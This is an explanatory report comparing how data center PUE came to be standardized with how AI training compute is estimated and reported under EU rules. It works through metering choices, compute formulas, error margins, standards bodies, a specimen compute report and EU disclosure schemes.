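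A meter at the UPS can also count power used by non-computing equipment. At some sites, the UPS powers coolers between the racks as well as the servers. The Data Center Metrics Task Force's *Recommendations for Measuring and Reporting Overall Data Center Efficiency* (2011) told operators to meter these coolers separately and subtract their power from the UPS reading. If the 1,000 kW in the example included 50 kW for coolers, the correct PUE would be 1,400 ÷ 950, or 1.47, instead of 1.40.

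Even with better meters, it can be unclear what counts as IT energy. The ISO proof lists fans and pumps inside the racks as part of IT energy, but its most precise category excludes "non-IT loads". An operator could reasonably count a rack fan's energy as IT energy or exclude it as a non-IT load.

### From a cold night to a full year

The original PUE divided one power reading by another, so operators could choose to measure when the result would look best. Mission Critical's article mentions readings taken on a cold night with the chillers off. Imagine a site whose servers draw a steady 1,000 kW. Its overhead is 150 kW on a winter night, 450 kW on a summer afternoon and 300 kW on average over the year. The operator could truthfully report a PUE of 1.15, 1.45 or 1.30, but only 1.30 would reflect the site's energy use over the whole year.

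In May 2011, the US task force told operators to base the metric on energy used over 12 consecutive months. Mission Critical later called the use of a power snapshot one of the loopholes in the original metric. Alexandra Sullivan, who worked on the Energy Star program, said in 2011 that many facilities still measured power rather than energy.

For operators without energy meters, the task force kept an entry-level "category 0", which divides the year's highest total power reading by its highest IT power reading. This stopped operators from picking a cold night for the measurement, but the two peaks may occur at different times. If total power peaks at 1,400 kW in July, when the servers draw 900 kW, the July ratio is 1.56. If the servers peak at 1,000 kW in December, the category 0 ratio is 1.40, which the site may never have had.

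The ISO proof has no category 0. It requires total energy and IT energy for the same 12 months, and treats a ratio for any other period as an "interim" PUE. Operators must also add up the year's energy before dividing. Suppose a site uses 1,200 MWh to deliver 1,000 MWh to its servers in one half of the year, and 800 MWh to deliver 500 MWh in the other. The half-year PUEs are 1.20 and 1.60, which average 1.40, but the annual PUE is 2,000 ÷ 1,500, or 1.33.

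Measuring energy rather than power also makes the reading schedule less important. A kilowatt-hour meter continuously totals consumption, so an operator who reads it once a month gets the same annual figure as one who reads it every 15 minutes. Frequent readings mainly help the operator see when the site wastes energy. A power meter keeps no running total, so it can miss large changes in power between readings. The ISO proof allows power meters only at existing sites, requires automatic readings at least every five minutes, and puts the result in the lowest category.

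Google noted that it measured throughout the year, not just in cooler seasons. Google's *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption* gives a fleet PUE of 1.09 for the latest 12 months and 1.08 for the latest quarter. But Google includes a data center only once it has reached "stable operations", which leaves out the early months, when a half-empty building usually has its worst PUE. This exclusion is reasonable for judging a mature fleet, but it would be wrong for adding up all the energy a company wasted.

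### Design figures and equipment labels

Before a data center opens, its operator can calculate PUE only from the design. ISO calls this figure a designed PUE and defines it as a projection. This becomes a problem when an operator keeps advertising the projection after the site has meters. Silicon UK reported that when Joe Kava, Google's data center chief, announced a 12-month average PUE of 1.14 for 2011, he stressed that the company used real operating data rather than design specifications or best-case scenarios.

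Designs often assume that the building is full. A site with 300 kW of fixed overhead and another 0.2 kW for every kilowatt of IT load would have a PUE of 1.30 at its planned IT load of 3,000 kW. If customers had installed only 600 kW of servers after a year, its PUE would be 1.70. A customer who paid for 1.30 would not be getting it, even though the designers may have made no mistake.

The Green Grid also barred operators from substituting nameplate ratings, the maximum power printed on a machine's label, for measurements. Servers normally draw less than this maximum, so using the ratings overstates IT energy and understates PUE. If a site draws 780 kW and its servers draw 600 kW, its PUE is 1.30. If the servers' nameplate ratings add up to 700 kW, an operator who used them would report a PUE of 1.11.

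Meters have errors too. The ISO proof requires accuracy class 2 or better, which in ordinary conditions means an error of up to about 2%. In the worst case, one meter reads 2% high and the other 2% low, so a site with a true PUE of 1.10 could report anything from 1.06 to 1.14. Two sites whose reported PUEs differ by 0.01 may therefore be equally efficient.

### Estimating compute from chips and hours

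The European Commission lets developers use any method to estimate training compute and describes two. The hardware-based estimate starts from the machines:

C = N × L × H × U

Here, C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, L is how long they run, in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and U is utilization, the average share of that peak speed the chips achieve. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer calculates compute for each period separately and adds the results.

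People confuse FLOP with FLOP per second, much as they confused energy with power when calculating PUE. The law firm WilmerHale's summary, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, describes training compute as a cumulative number of operations "per second". A developer who followed that definition would report the speed of its computers, which doesn't depend on how long it trained the model.

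A chip's peak speed is equivalent to a nameplate rating. Chips fall short of it because they wait for data from memory or from one another. The developer usually knows N, L and H quite well, so most of the uncertainty is in U.

Take a developer that uses 6,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 50 days. The Commission puts the peak speed of an H100 at 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second, and 50 days is 4.32 million seconds. At full speed, the chips would perform about 2.56 × 10^25 operations. What they actually perform depends on utilization:

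| Utilization | Training compute | Above the EU's 10^25 threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP | No |
| 45% | 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes |
| 50% | 1.28 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes |

The result crosses the threshold at about 39%. A developer that had no measurements and wanted to avoid the extra duties could assume 35%.

The Commission itself assumed 50% utilization in two worked examples, because the models' published descriptions gave only chip-hours. One example was an image model trained for 200,000 A100 chip-hours. At 50% utilization and a rounded peak speed, it used about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, just over the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models. At 45%, it would have been just under. An assumed utilization is good enough to show roughly how much compute such models use, which was the Commission's aim, but not to decide whether a particular model is above the threshold.

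Utilization also has several meanings. Monitoring software often reports the share of time a chip is busy, but a chip can be busy 95% of the time while performing only 40% of the operations it could. In the 6,000-chip example, using 95% instead of 40% would raise the compute estimate from 1.03 × 10^25 to 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

The running time and the utilization figure must cover the same period, as total energy and IT energy must in PUE. If the chips stood idle for 5 of the 50 days because of breakdowns, and the developer measured 40% utilization only while they were working, the right calculation uses 45 days and gives 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 50 days gives 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly puts the model above the threshold.

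### Estimating compute from parameters and tokens

The architecture-based estimate starts from the model instead of the machines. In general, it is the number of training passes multiplied by the operations in each pass. For many language models, this simplifies to:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. The 6 comes from the arithmetic that each parameter needs for each token:

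- In the forward pass, the chip multiplies an input by the parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which takes 2 operations.
- In the backward pass, it takes 2 operations to work out how the error depends on that input, so that it can pass the correction to earlier layers.
- It takes another 2 operations to work out how the error depends on the parameter itself, so that it can adjust it.

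This method gave 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP for the earlier example, with 200 billion parameters and 7 trillion tokens, and it doesn't require the developer to know anything about the chips.

D counts every token processed in training, including repeats. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 2.6 billion parameters trained for 164 passes over the same 61 billion tokens. It processed about 10 trillion tokens, which took about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. A developer that entered only the size of the dataset as D would report less than 1% of that compute.

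P causes a bigger problem. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which contain many groups of parameters and send each token through only a few of them. Consider a model with 600 billion parameters that uses 40 billion for any one token and trains on 15 trillion tokens:

| Parameters in the formula | Result |
|---|---|
| All 600 billion | 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| The 40 billion in use | 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP |

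The lower figure is right, because idle parameters are not used in the computation. The Commission defines P as the total number of parameters, but it offers the formula only for some dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. A developer that missed this condition would overstate its compute fifteenfold and could notify the Commission unnecessarily. A compute standard should define P as the number of parameters used for each token, which works both for dense models and for models that use only some of their parameters at a time.

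The formula also leaves out some work that grows with the length of the text. To process a token, a transformer, the usual design for language models, compares it with the tokens that came before. In a standard design, each layer has about 12 × width² parameters, where width is the number of values the model uses to represent a token. The forward pass through those parameters takes about 24 × width² operations per token, and the comparisons take about another 2 × context × width, where context is the length of the passage in tokens. Dividing one by the other gives the share that 6PD misses:

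Missing work ÷ counted work ≈ context ÷ (12 × width)

The missing work is about 4% of the counted work when a model with a width of 16,000 trains on passages of 8,000 tokens, and about 67% when the passages are 128,000 tokens long. Developers usually do only part of their training on passages that long, but if the total is near a threshold, even a short final stage could affect whether it crosses.

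The Commission tried to cover this in a footnote, where it treats the formula as safe when a model has many more parameters than one-twelfth of its context length in tokens. That appears to be a mistake, since the comparison should use the model's width instead of its parameter count. One-twelfth of a million-token context is only about 83,000, so practically every language model would pass the test, including ones for which the formula is badly wrong.

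### Using one estimate to check the other

A developer can combine the two methods to find errors. If the model with 200 billion parameters trained on the 6,000 chips for 50 days, its 8.4 × 10^24 operations imply a utilization of 33%. An implied utilization of 5% would suggest that the developer hadn't counted a lot of the chips' work, and 110% would be impossible.

Suppose counters on the chips show 45% utilization instead of 33%. The chips then performed 1.15 × 10^25 operations, about 3.1 × 10^24 more than the formula gives. Recomputing all the activations to save memory would take 2.8 × 10^24 operations, and repeating some steps after crashes might explain the rest. The Commission excludes recomputation, so the lower total would probably be the right one to report, even though the chips performed more than 10^25 operations.

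The check works only if developers measure utilization on the chips. They often calculate it instead, by dividing 6PD by the number of operations the chips could have performed at peak speed. Putting that percentage into the hardware formula gives 6PD again, so the two estimates will agree even if the developer used the wrong number of tokens.

Architecture-based estimates are better for a long, regular pre-training run. Hardware-based estimates are better for a mixture of jobs, such as reinforcement learning in which several models run at once, because the developer can add up chip-hours without writing a formula for each job. An outsider can also compare chip-hours with cloud bills.

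### Counting low-precision operations

Chips can store numbers in more or fewer bits. Using fewer bits makes numbers less precise but lets the chip work faster, so an H100 can perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision.

The architecture-based formula doesn't include numerical precision, but a developer using the hardware-based method has to choose the peak speed that matches the precision of the run. If the run that took 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP moved from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers and finished in half the time, the count would be the same, but a developer that kept using the 16-bit peak speed of 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second would report only 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer that switches precision partway through has to calculate each part separately.

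A compute rule could count an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one, much as PUE rules already weight different forms of energy. One argument for this is that 8-bit operations are cheaper, so as developers adopt them, a fixed, unweighted threshold will cover companies that spend less.

Counting all operations equally, whatever their precision, is still the better rule for finding capable models. Developers use low precision when they expect the model to turn out almost as good, and if operations were weighted by precision, they could halve their reported compute by switching. This argument may eventually weaken if models using very low precision need many more operations to make up for the lost detail. Developers should report the precision they used so that regulators can see whether the rule still makes sense.

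### The 30% margin

The guidelines require a developer's compute estimate to be accurate, in the developer's best judgment, to within 30% of the reported figure. Developers must also document their method, assumptions and uncertainty. A 30% error would make PUE useless, since the true value behind a reported 1.20 could be anywhere from 0.84, which is impossible, to 1.56, which is poor. For most compute figures, the margin is harmless. For example, a developer that reports 10^24 FLOP is far below the systemic-risk threshold even if the true figure is 30% higher.

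Near the threshold, an error within the margin can change whether a model is reported as over or under it. If a developer reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the true value could be anywhere between 5.6 × 10^24 and 1.04 × 10^25. Any report above about 7.7 × 10^24 could therefore belong to a model over the threshold. In the 6,000-chip example, a developer that assumed 35% utilization when the true figure was 45% would report 9.0 × 10^24 instead of 1.15 × 10^25, an error just inside the margin.

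The phrase "best judgement" offers some protection, because a developer that believed 45% was more likely should not report 35%. But an honest developer can find several defensible values, and a regulator would struggle to prove why the developer chose the lowest.

A standard could fix this by comparing the top of a developer's error range with the threshold. A developer that reported 8 × 10^24 with an error of 30% would count as above 10^25 unless it improved its estimate. If it reduced the error to 5%, it could report up to about 9.5 × 10^24 and stay below. The rule would initially count some models as above the threshold when they are under it, but their developers could correct this by measuring more carefully. Better measurement would therefore help developers, whereas it usually made an operator's PUE score worse.

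The Commission asks developers to give the figure in a notification to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, which is as much detail as a 30% margin can support. But 9.96 × 10^24 and 1.04 × 10^25 both round to 1.0 × 10^25, and only the second is over the threshold. Developers should therefore compare the unrounded figure with the threshold and round it afterwards.

### When a plan has to become a measurement

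The Commission wants developers to estimate cumulative training compute before they start the large pre-training run. If the estimate is over the threshold, they must notify the Commission within two weeks. If it is under, they should keep tracking the compute they have used and expect to use throughout the model's life.

A regulator needs this early estimate because a measurement would arrive too late to influence the training. But the developer that planned to train a 200-billion-parameter model on 7 trillion tokens might find that the model is still improving and continue to 9 trillion. Total training compute would then rise from 8.4 × 10^24 to 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, crossing the threshold at about 8.3 trillion tokens. An early estimate is like a designed PUE, and nobody should present it as a result once the run is over.

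A compute reporting standard should have developers report a planned figure before the main training run, a measured figure when it ends, and an updated figure before release. They should update the figure again if later training adds more than a few percent or takes the model over a threshold. A developer can have a measured total on the day training stops, whereas a data center operator needs a year of operation to calculate an annual PUE.

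To produce that total, the developer needs something like a kilowatt-hour meter, which keeps a running count. The developer's training software can calculate the number of operations in each training step from the parameters in use and the length of the text, and add it to the total when the step finishes. The total would then automatically reflect extra tokens and changes to the model. The developer should also log the number and type of chips, their running time, the numerical precision, and the utilization recorded by the chips' own counters. All of this has to be collected during training.

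How much detail a developer needs to report depends on how close its total is to the threshold. A developer whose highest plausible total is a tenth of the threshold could report a single estimate. A developer within 30% of the threshold, on either side, should use both methods and explain any difference between them. This is similar to ISO's advice to use better meters for a PUE of 1.15 or lower.

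A standard also needs a default for developers that have lost or never kept records, and ISO's treatment of purchased cooling is a useful model. Under the November 2025 proof, operators ask the supplier how much electricity it used for each unit of cooling, and assume 0.4 if they can't find out. In the proof's example, the supplier's real figure is 0.2. For the earlier site that bought chilled water instead of running chillers, the default gives a PUE of 1.45 and a supplier's figure of 0.2 would give 1.25, so the operator has a good reason to ask.

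A compute standard could set default utilization at 60%, for example. The developer with 6,000 chips would then have to report 1.54 × 10^25 FLOP unless it had records to support a lower figure. A default of 35% would instead reward the developer for not keeping records.

Finally, the developer should state next to the number what method it used, whether the figure is planned or measured, and how large the error might be. Otherwise, readers can mistake a change of method for a change in the model. A data center that moved its meter from the UPS to the servers could report a PUE of 1.46 instead of 1.40 and appear to have wasted more energy. Similarly, a developer that used chip counters for one model and 6PD for the next could report 1.15 × 10^25 and then 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, and appear to have cut its training compute by about a quarter, even though it trained both models the same way.

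## Agreeing on one standard and one form of report

By 2009, many data centers had a PUE, but the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was about to introduce a metric of its own. It planned to give its Energy Star label to efficient data centers, and in September it proposed to rate them by energy usage effectiveness, or EUE. Cabling Installation & Maintenance's *Adopting best practices for efficient energy use* gives the formula:

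EUE = total source energy ÷ energy measured at the UPS

EPA wanted a measure that covered gas, diesel and other fuels as well as electricity, according to McLaughlin's *Putting a number on data center energy efficiency* (2010). The industry replied that PUE could already do this. By November, EPA had given way, and its *ENERGY STAR Data Center Infrastructure Rating Development Update* (2009) announced that the metric would be called PUE but that "the value remains the same".

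### The American agreement

On January 13, 2010, EPA and the Department of Energy met six other organizations to agree on how to measure PUE:

- the Green Grid
- the Uptime Institute
- 7x24 Exchange, an association for people who run critical facilities
- the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association
- the US Green Building Council, which certifies buildings
- ASHRAE, the society of heating and cooling engineers that writes many American building standards

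ENERGY STAR's one-page *Data Center Industry Leaders Reach Agreement on Guiding Principles for Energy Efficiency* (2010) sets out their principles. They preferred PUE based on source energy. Under the principles, operators should measure IT energy at least at the UPS output, and over time move the measurement closer to the servers. Total energy should include all energy that crosses from the utility to the data center. Apart from the promised improvement in metering, this was very close to the metric EPA had called EUE before giving up that name.

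The UPS was a practical choice. Of the 121 data centers that sent EPA data, 108 had readings from UPS meters and only 42 had them from PDUs. Requiring PDU readings would have been more accurate, but most sites could not have complied. The average PUE in the EPA data was 1.91, with a range from 1.25 to 3.75. The sample was much larger than the 22 sites the Green Grid could cite in 2007.

EPA also decided for itself how to use PUE. It scored each site from 1 to 100 by comparing the site's actual PUE with the PUE a model predicted from its UPS energy, rather than ranking sites by PUE alone. In EPA's example, two sites had a predicted PUE of 1.87. The one that achieved 1.73 scored 60, and the one that achieved 1.64 by cooling with outside air scored 70. Neither would have earned the label, which required 75. EPA also considered adjusting for backup equipment, but decided against it because the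 adjustment would have discouraged efficient design.

### From two task forces to ISO

A second group, the Global Taskforce, had been meeting since March 2009. It included the two US agencies, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Japan's economy ministry, Japan's Green IT Promotion Council and the Green Grid. The Global Taskforce (2012) noted that companies with sites around the world often applied the metrics inconsistently. The group issued joint statements on PUE in February 2011, on carbon, green energy and reused heat in October 2012, and on productivity in March 2014.

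The two groups shared members but produced different rules. The Data Center Metrics Task Force, which grew out of the January 2010 meeting, gave an example of a site with 1,000,000 kWh of IT energy, 305,000 kWh of other electricity and 1,300,000 kWh of purchased chilled water. The American rules multiplied chilled water by 0.31, for a PUE of 1.71. The global rules multiplied it by 0.4, for a PUE of 1.83. Both figures were legitimate, because the global rules allowed regional weights.

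Japan's council had a more ambitious proposal, datacenter performance per energy (DPPE):

DPPE = utilization of IT equipment × its rated work per unit of energy × (1 ÷ PUE) × (1 ÷ (1 − green share of energy))

In its February 2011 statement, the global task force was still considering DPPE as a single score for a whole data center. DPPE covered the servers, which PUE did not, but it multiplied its parts, so a strength in one could hide a weakness in another. For example, a site with a PUE of 2.0 and half its energy from green sources would score the same as a site with the same servers, a PUE of 1.0 and no green energy.

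In its last statement, published by JEITA, the task force recommended showing several metrics side by side on a chart instead. It warned that even a chart gives some metrics more weight than others, depending on which ones the operator includes and where each axis ends. The members could not agree on a general measure of how well IT equipment works. They recommended data center energy productivity, but let each company define "useful work" for itself.

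DPPE disappeared as a score, but its parts survived in separate standards that ISO later published for renewable energy, server efficiency and server utilization. The introduction to ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Data centres key performance indicators — Part 2* (2026) notes that the series does not combine its indicators into an overall score unless otherwise specified.

In 2012, the Green Grid collected its separate papers on PUE into one text, *PUE: A Comprehensive Examination of the Metric*. It published the text as a book with ASHRAE in 2013, according to ASHRAE's *Data Centers Where and How Should PUE Be Improved*. The text gave the international committee a complete set of definitions to start from.

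ISO and IEC, its partner for electrical standards, published the first international edition, *Information technology — Data centres — Key performance indicators — Part 2*, in April 2016. They withdrew it on January 16, 2026, when the second edition replaced it. A note in the new edition still credits the Green Grid with developing PUE.

Europe has its own version, EN 50600-4-2, from the electrical standards body CENELEC. According to DIN, the German standards institute, CENELEC wrote it under a mandate from the European Commission and based it on the 2016 ISO text, though the two are not identical. CENELEC has since issued a correction and an amendment to *Information technology* (2017). In December 2025, it marked the standard for revision, and a new draft is under way.

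Until Europe adopts a new text, an operator's PUE can depend on which edition it uses. The 2026 ISO edition kept the rule that EUDCA had opposed, which counts the electricity used by heat pumps that prepare heat for export. By EUDCA's account, the diagrams in the existing standards on heat reuse exclude this electricity, so the earlier example of a site with heat pumps would have a PUE of 1.4 under the new edition and 1.2 under those diagrams. The new edition also allows boundaries based on "other parameters", which EUDCA had thought could allow operators to exclude the pumps, so the dispute may continue.

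### ASHRAE's alternative

ASHRAE had helped write the American principles and had co-published the Green Grid's book, yet its own efficiency standard ended up without PUE. The first draft of Standard 90.4, in February 2015, relied on a version called Design PUE. Data Center Knowledge reported that the main objection came from colocation companies, which rent space to many customers. These companies have to keep some space free, so their buildings often run partly empty and have a poor PUE.

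ASHRAE's second draft, in August 2015, used two other measures and kept PUE as an option. The third, in January 2016, removed it altogether. The final standard came out that September with these measures:

- The mechanical load component is the energy used for cooling divided by the energy used by IT equipment.
- The electrical loss component is the share of electricity lost on its way to the IT equipment.

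They resemble the cooling and power load factors in the Green Grid's 2007 paper, but ASHRAE set a limit for each. A design that exceeds one limit can still pass if its total is within the two limits combined. If the limits were 0.20 for cooling and 0.10 for electrical losses, a design with 0.23 and 0.05 would exceed the cooling limit but still pass, because its total of 0.28 would be below the combined limit of 0.30.

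*ASHRAE's New Data Center Efficiency Standard is Out* (Sverdlik, 2016) reports that ASHRAE set the requirements so that only the worst fifth of data centers would fail. The standard, 90.4, isn't law, but local officials rely on ASHRAE's standards when they issue building permits. PUE is poorly suited to this because officials have to judge a design before there is any energy use to measure.

Standard 90.4 never became as well known as PUE. Almost three years after it was published, Mission Critical reported that many people in the industry were still not fully aware of it, and said PUE was more widely used because it was simple: a manager could easily calculate "(or guess)" it. But 90.4 is still in place. The current edition is ASHRAE's *Energy Standard for Data Centers* (2025), and in February 2026 the society's president wrote to the Department of Energy about using the standard for AI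 data centers.

### What the industry gained by going first

The Green Grid had published a definition almost three years before EPA needed one. EPA said it preferred to use an existing standardized metric, so the industry's definition became the starting point, and anyone who wanted a different one had to argue for a change. The government then helped spread it. In January 2010, the Department of Energy gave HP, one of the Green Grid's founders, $7.4 million to develop a modular data center, on condition that its PUE did not exceed 1.25.

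The larger gain came from leaving out server efficiency. PUE measures only the building's efficiency, and several of the Green Grid's founders sold servers or the chips inside them. The 2010 principles said the group hoped to address IT productivity later, but four years on, the global task force had no agreed measure for it. There were legitimate reasons for this, since useful work is hard to define, but a regulator starting from nothing might have refused to rate a data center without measuring its computers' efficiency.

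EPA did get source energy and annual totals into a metric that had begun as a ratio of two power readings. Regulators who join late can apparently change how a metric is calculated more easily than they can change what it covers.

### What has to accompany a PUE

The American task force's 2011 rules put the measurement level into the metric's name. Operators were to report PUE₁ if they measured at the UPS, PUE₂ if they measured at the PDU, and PUE₃ if they measured at the servers. A PUE without its subscript did not comply. The Green Grid used a longer notation, writing PUE₁ as PUE with the subscript "L1,YC", for level 1, a yearly period and continuous measurement.

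The ISO standard adds the date on which the measurement period ended. One of its examples is:

> Data centre Z, PUE₂ (2013-12-31) = 1.50

This means that data center Z had a PUE of 1.50 over the 12 months ending December 31, 2013, with IT energy measured at the PDU or its equivalent. If the date were June 30, 2013, the figure would cover July 2012 to June 2013. The operator must also state the data center's boundary.

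Figures that don't meet the definition need another name, so operators have to label interim PUEs as iPUE, partial ones as pPUE and designed ones as dPUE. The 2026 edition added mPUE for data centers in mixed-use buildings. If an operator can't account for all the energy the standard requires, it can't call the result a PUE.

When an operator publishes its PUE, it must also give its name and at least the country or region of the site. Where authorities require more, it must have these ready on request:

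- total energy and IT energy for the period
- the dates of the measurements and the accuracy of the meters
- the size of the computer rooms
- the altitude, and the range and average of outdoor temperature and humidity

Anyone with the two energy totals can recalculate the PUE. The weather data help explain why a site in Singapore has a higher PUE than one in Sweden, although the standard forbids using PUE to compare them. The 2011 American rules only advised caution in making such comparisons.

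This format doesn't include the edition of the standard, so the site with the heat pumps could report 1.2 one year and 1.4 the next without showing that only the rules had changed. The subscript is also easy to drop. If a sales brochure lists a PUE₁ of 1.40 as a PUE of 1.40, a reader may compare it with a competitor's PUE₃.

### Standards for training compute

As of late 2026, training compute doesn't appear to have an equivalent of the ISO standard for PUE. The nearest thing to a common form is in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 that developers can sign to help show they comply with the AI Act. On its Model Documentation Form, developers report how long training took, how much computation and energy it used, and how they measured or estimated the computation.

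The AI Act allows the Commission to set measurement methods in a further legal act, so that documentation is "comparable and verifiable". Until such an act exists, developers describe their method on the form in their own words. They should say whether they have used the Commission's wide count for systemic risk or its narrow count for general-purpose models.

The closest counterpart to the Green Grid is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In 2024 it published a nonbinding brief on measuring training compute. By then, the US executive order had already set its threshold of 10^26 operations, and in 2025 the European Commission issued detailed rules. AI developers therefore had less freedom than the Green Grid to define the metric before governments used it.

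The formal standards bodies have mostly worked on other parts of AI:

- CENELEC and its sister organization CEN have a joint committee on AI. The Commission's 2023 request to them concerned high-risk systems, with topics such as risk management and data quality.
- ISO and IEC's committee on AI belongs to the same parent committee as the group responsible for PUE. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organization manages AI, not how it counts operations.
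- The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a framework for managing AI risks in 2023, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models.

Without a common standard, developers have to follow each law's definition. The EU's definition differs from the American ones on synthetic data and integer operations, so a developer that sells in the EU and both states may need two compute totals for one model, much as the data center with chilled water had two PUEs.

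A future standard could gain legal force quickly, because California already requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks. Regulators and outside researchers should therefore help write the standard from the start, along with the developers who know how training works. The text should also be free. The ISO standard for PUE costs 159 Swiss francs, which is a small sum for an operator but an unnecessary obstacle for members of the public who want to know what a legally required number means.

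### A specimen compute report

The following report covers the imaginary model with 200 billion parameters. Its developer trained it on 7 trillion tokens, including text that a larger model wrote.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and developer | Example-200B, Example AI |
| Training compute | **1.04 × 10^25 FLOP** |
| Likely range | 9.9 × 10^24 to 1.09 × 10^25 |
| Rules used | European Commission guidelines, July 2025 edition, cumulative count |
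| Status | Measured, before release |
| Period | Synthetic data: May 2026. Training: August 12 to September 30, 2026 |
| Counted | Training: 8.4 × 10^24. Private synthetic data, including discarded samples: 2.0 × 10^24 |
| Left out | Recomputation: 2.8 × 10^24. Steps repeated after crashes: 3 × 10^23. Reward models: 2 × 10^23 |
| Other models used | The model that wrote the synthetic data took 4.5 × 10^25 to train (not counted) |
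| Method | Training: running count from the software log, error 2%. Synthetic data: 2 × parameters × tokens written, error 15% |
| Hardware check | 6,000 H100 chips for 50 days, 16-bit, 45% utilization from chip counters: 1.15 × 10^25. Recomputation and repeated steps explain the difference from the training count |
| Position against thresholds | Above the EU's 10^25. Below 10^26 in California and New York, with or without synthetic data |
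| Earlier figure | Planned on August 1: 9.8 × 10^24, for 6.5 trillion tokens |
| Use | Identifies models for review. Does not rank models by capability or risk |
| Responsible person and date | Name, position, October 5, 2026 |

The range comes from adding the two possible errors, which are about 1.7 × 10^23 (2% of 8.4 × 10^24) and 3 × 10^23 (15% of 2.0 × 10^24). Most of the uncertainty comes from the synthetic data, although it makes up less than a fifth of the total. The lower end of the range is below the threshold, so a developer that wanted to dispute its classification would know which records to improve.

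Listing the excluded items lets a regulator recalculate the total if it disagrees with the developer or changes the rules. If it decided that steps repeated after crashes should count, it could add 3 × 10^23 and get 1.07 × 10^25 without asking for another report. The planned figure shows that the model crossed the threshold because the developer trained it for longer, not because someone changed the method.

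People will quote the number without the table, so a standard should also prescribe a short form:

> Example-200B, training compute (EU 2025, measured, 2026-09-30) = 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, range 0.99–1.09

The brackets contain the same information as ISO's subscript and date, plus the edition of the rules. Words make the line longer than a code would, but readers can understand them without looking anything up, and an editor who removes the brackets will at least know what they are cutting.

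## Deciding what regulators receive and what the public sees

The specimen report lists the chips, the running time, the source of the synthetic data and the compute the developer left out of its total. Regulators and competitors could both use all of this, so someone has to decide who may read each entry. For most of PUE's history, no law decided this for data centers, and each operator chose what to publish.

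### When publication was voluntary

Google began publishing its PUE in 2008 and has kept updating it. Facebook put live readings from two of its sites online in 2013. Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud company, didn't give a figure for its whole fleet until 2024, when it reported 1.15 for the previous year. All three design their own buildings and fill them with their own servers, which makes it much easier to get a low PUE. A bank with an old server room in its basement had little to gain from publishing its PUE.

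Anyone who judged the industry by figures like Google's would have been too optimistic. Google's fleet average PUE of 1.09 means an overhead of 9%, while the Uptime Institute's industry average of around 1.5 means about 50%. The 121 data centers that sent figures to the EPA did not have to impress customers with them, and one reported a PUE of 3.75.

Selective publication can produce a gap like this even if nobody reports a false number. Suppose 100 data centers have the same IT load. Twenty have a PUE of 1.2 and eighty have 1.7, so the average is 1.60. If 15 of the efficient sites and only 5 of the others publish their figures, the published average is about 1.33. A company with several sites can create the same effect by advertising its best one, so a fleet average is more informative.

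### The EU's reporting scheme

The EU made reporting compulsory through its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive. The duty covers data centers with at least 500 kW of installed IT power, except those that serve only defense or civil protection. Delegated Regulation 2024/1364 sets out the details. Operators had to send their first reports by September 15, 2024, and the deadline is now May 15 each year. They report, among other things:

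- the site's location, type, floor area and installed IT power
- total energy and IT energy
- water use, including drinking water
- the amount and temperature of reused heat
- renewable energy, divided into certificates, purchase contracts and on-site generation
- server and storage capacity, and data traffic

Four indicators are calculated from these quantities: PUE, water usage effectiveness, the energy reuse factor, and the renewable energy factor (REF), which is renewable energy divided by total energy.

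Collecting the underlying quantities lets an authority catch mistakes that PUE alone would hide. Suppose a site with 5 MW of installed IT power reports 60 GWh of total energy and 50 GWh of IT energy for a year. Its PUE of 1.20 looks normal. But 5 MW of equipment running at full power for all 8,760 hours would use only 43.8 GWh, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. An authority could run this check automatically on every report.

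Testing submitted reports doesn't help when operators fail to report. Roughly 770 sites must report, according to Mereu (2026) in *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole*. An unnamed Commission official told reporters that only half of them did so in 2026. The EU averages could therefore have the same bias as voluntarily published figures. If the sites that reported had an average PUE of 1.35 and the other half averaged 1.65, the true average would be 1.50, assuming equal IT loads. Authorities should publish the response rate next to every average and follow up first with the operators that didn't report.

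The public sees much less than the authorities do. The directive requires operators to publish their information, except where the law protects trade secrets. However, the 2024 regulation treats figures for individual sites in the European database as confidential and makes only totals and averages public.

Operators have some good reasons to want their figures kept secret. Energy use shows how full a site is, which a customer could exploit when negotiating the rent. If one company rents the whole building, others can also infer something about that company's business from the figures. But a town can't learn from a national average how much water a nearby data center takes from its supply. Secrecy also keeps the figures from the people best placed to notice a mistake, such as a tenant whose own bills imply a different PUE. A rule could treat each item separately, protecting server capacity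 and data traffic while releasing annual water use.

### Labels from A to G

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), published on September 21, would partly lift this secrecy. Each site above 500 kW would receive a label from A, the most efficient, to G. According to Mereu, the label depends on energy use, water use, reuse of waste heat, clean energy generation and grid flexibility. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) describes flexibility as the ability to adjust electricity use when grid conditions change.

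The first labels should appear in 2027, with a review by the end of 2028. The regulation can enter into force only after the European Parliament and the Council have had two months to object. That period ran until late November 2026, and either institution could extend it by two more months.

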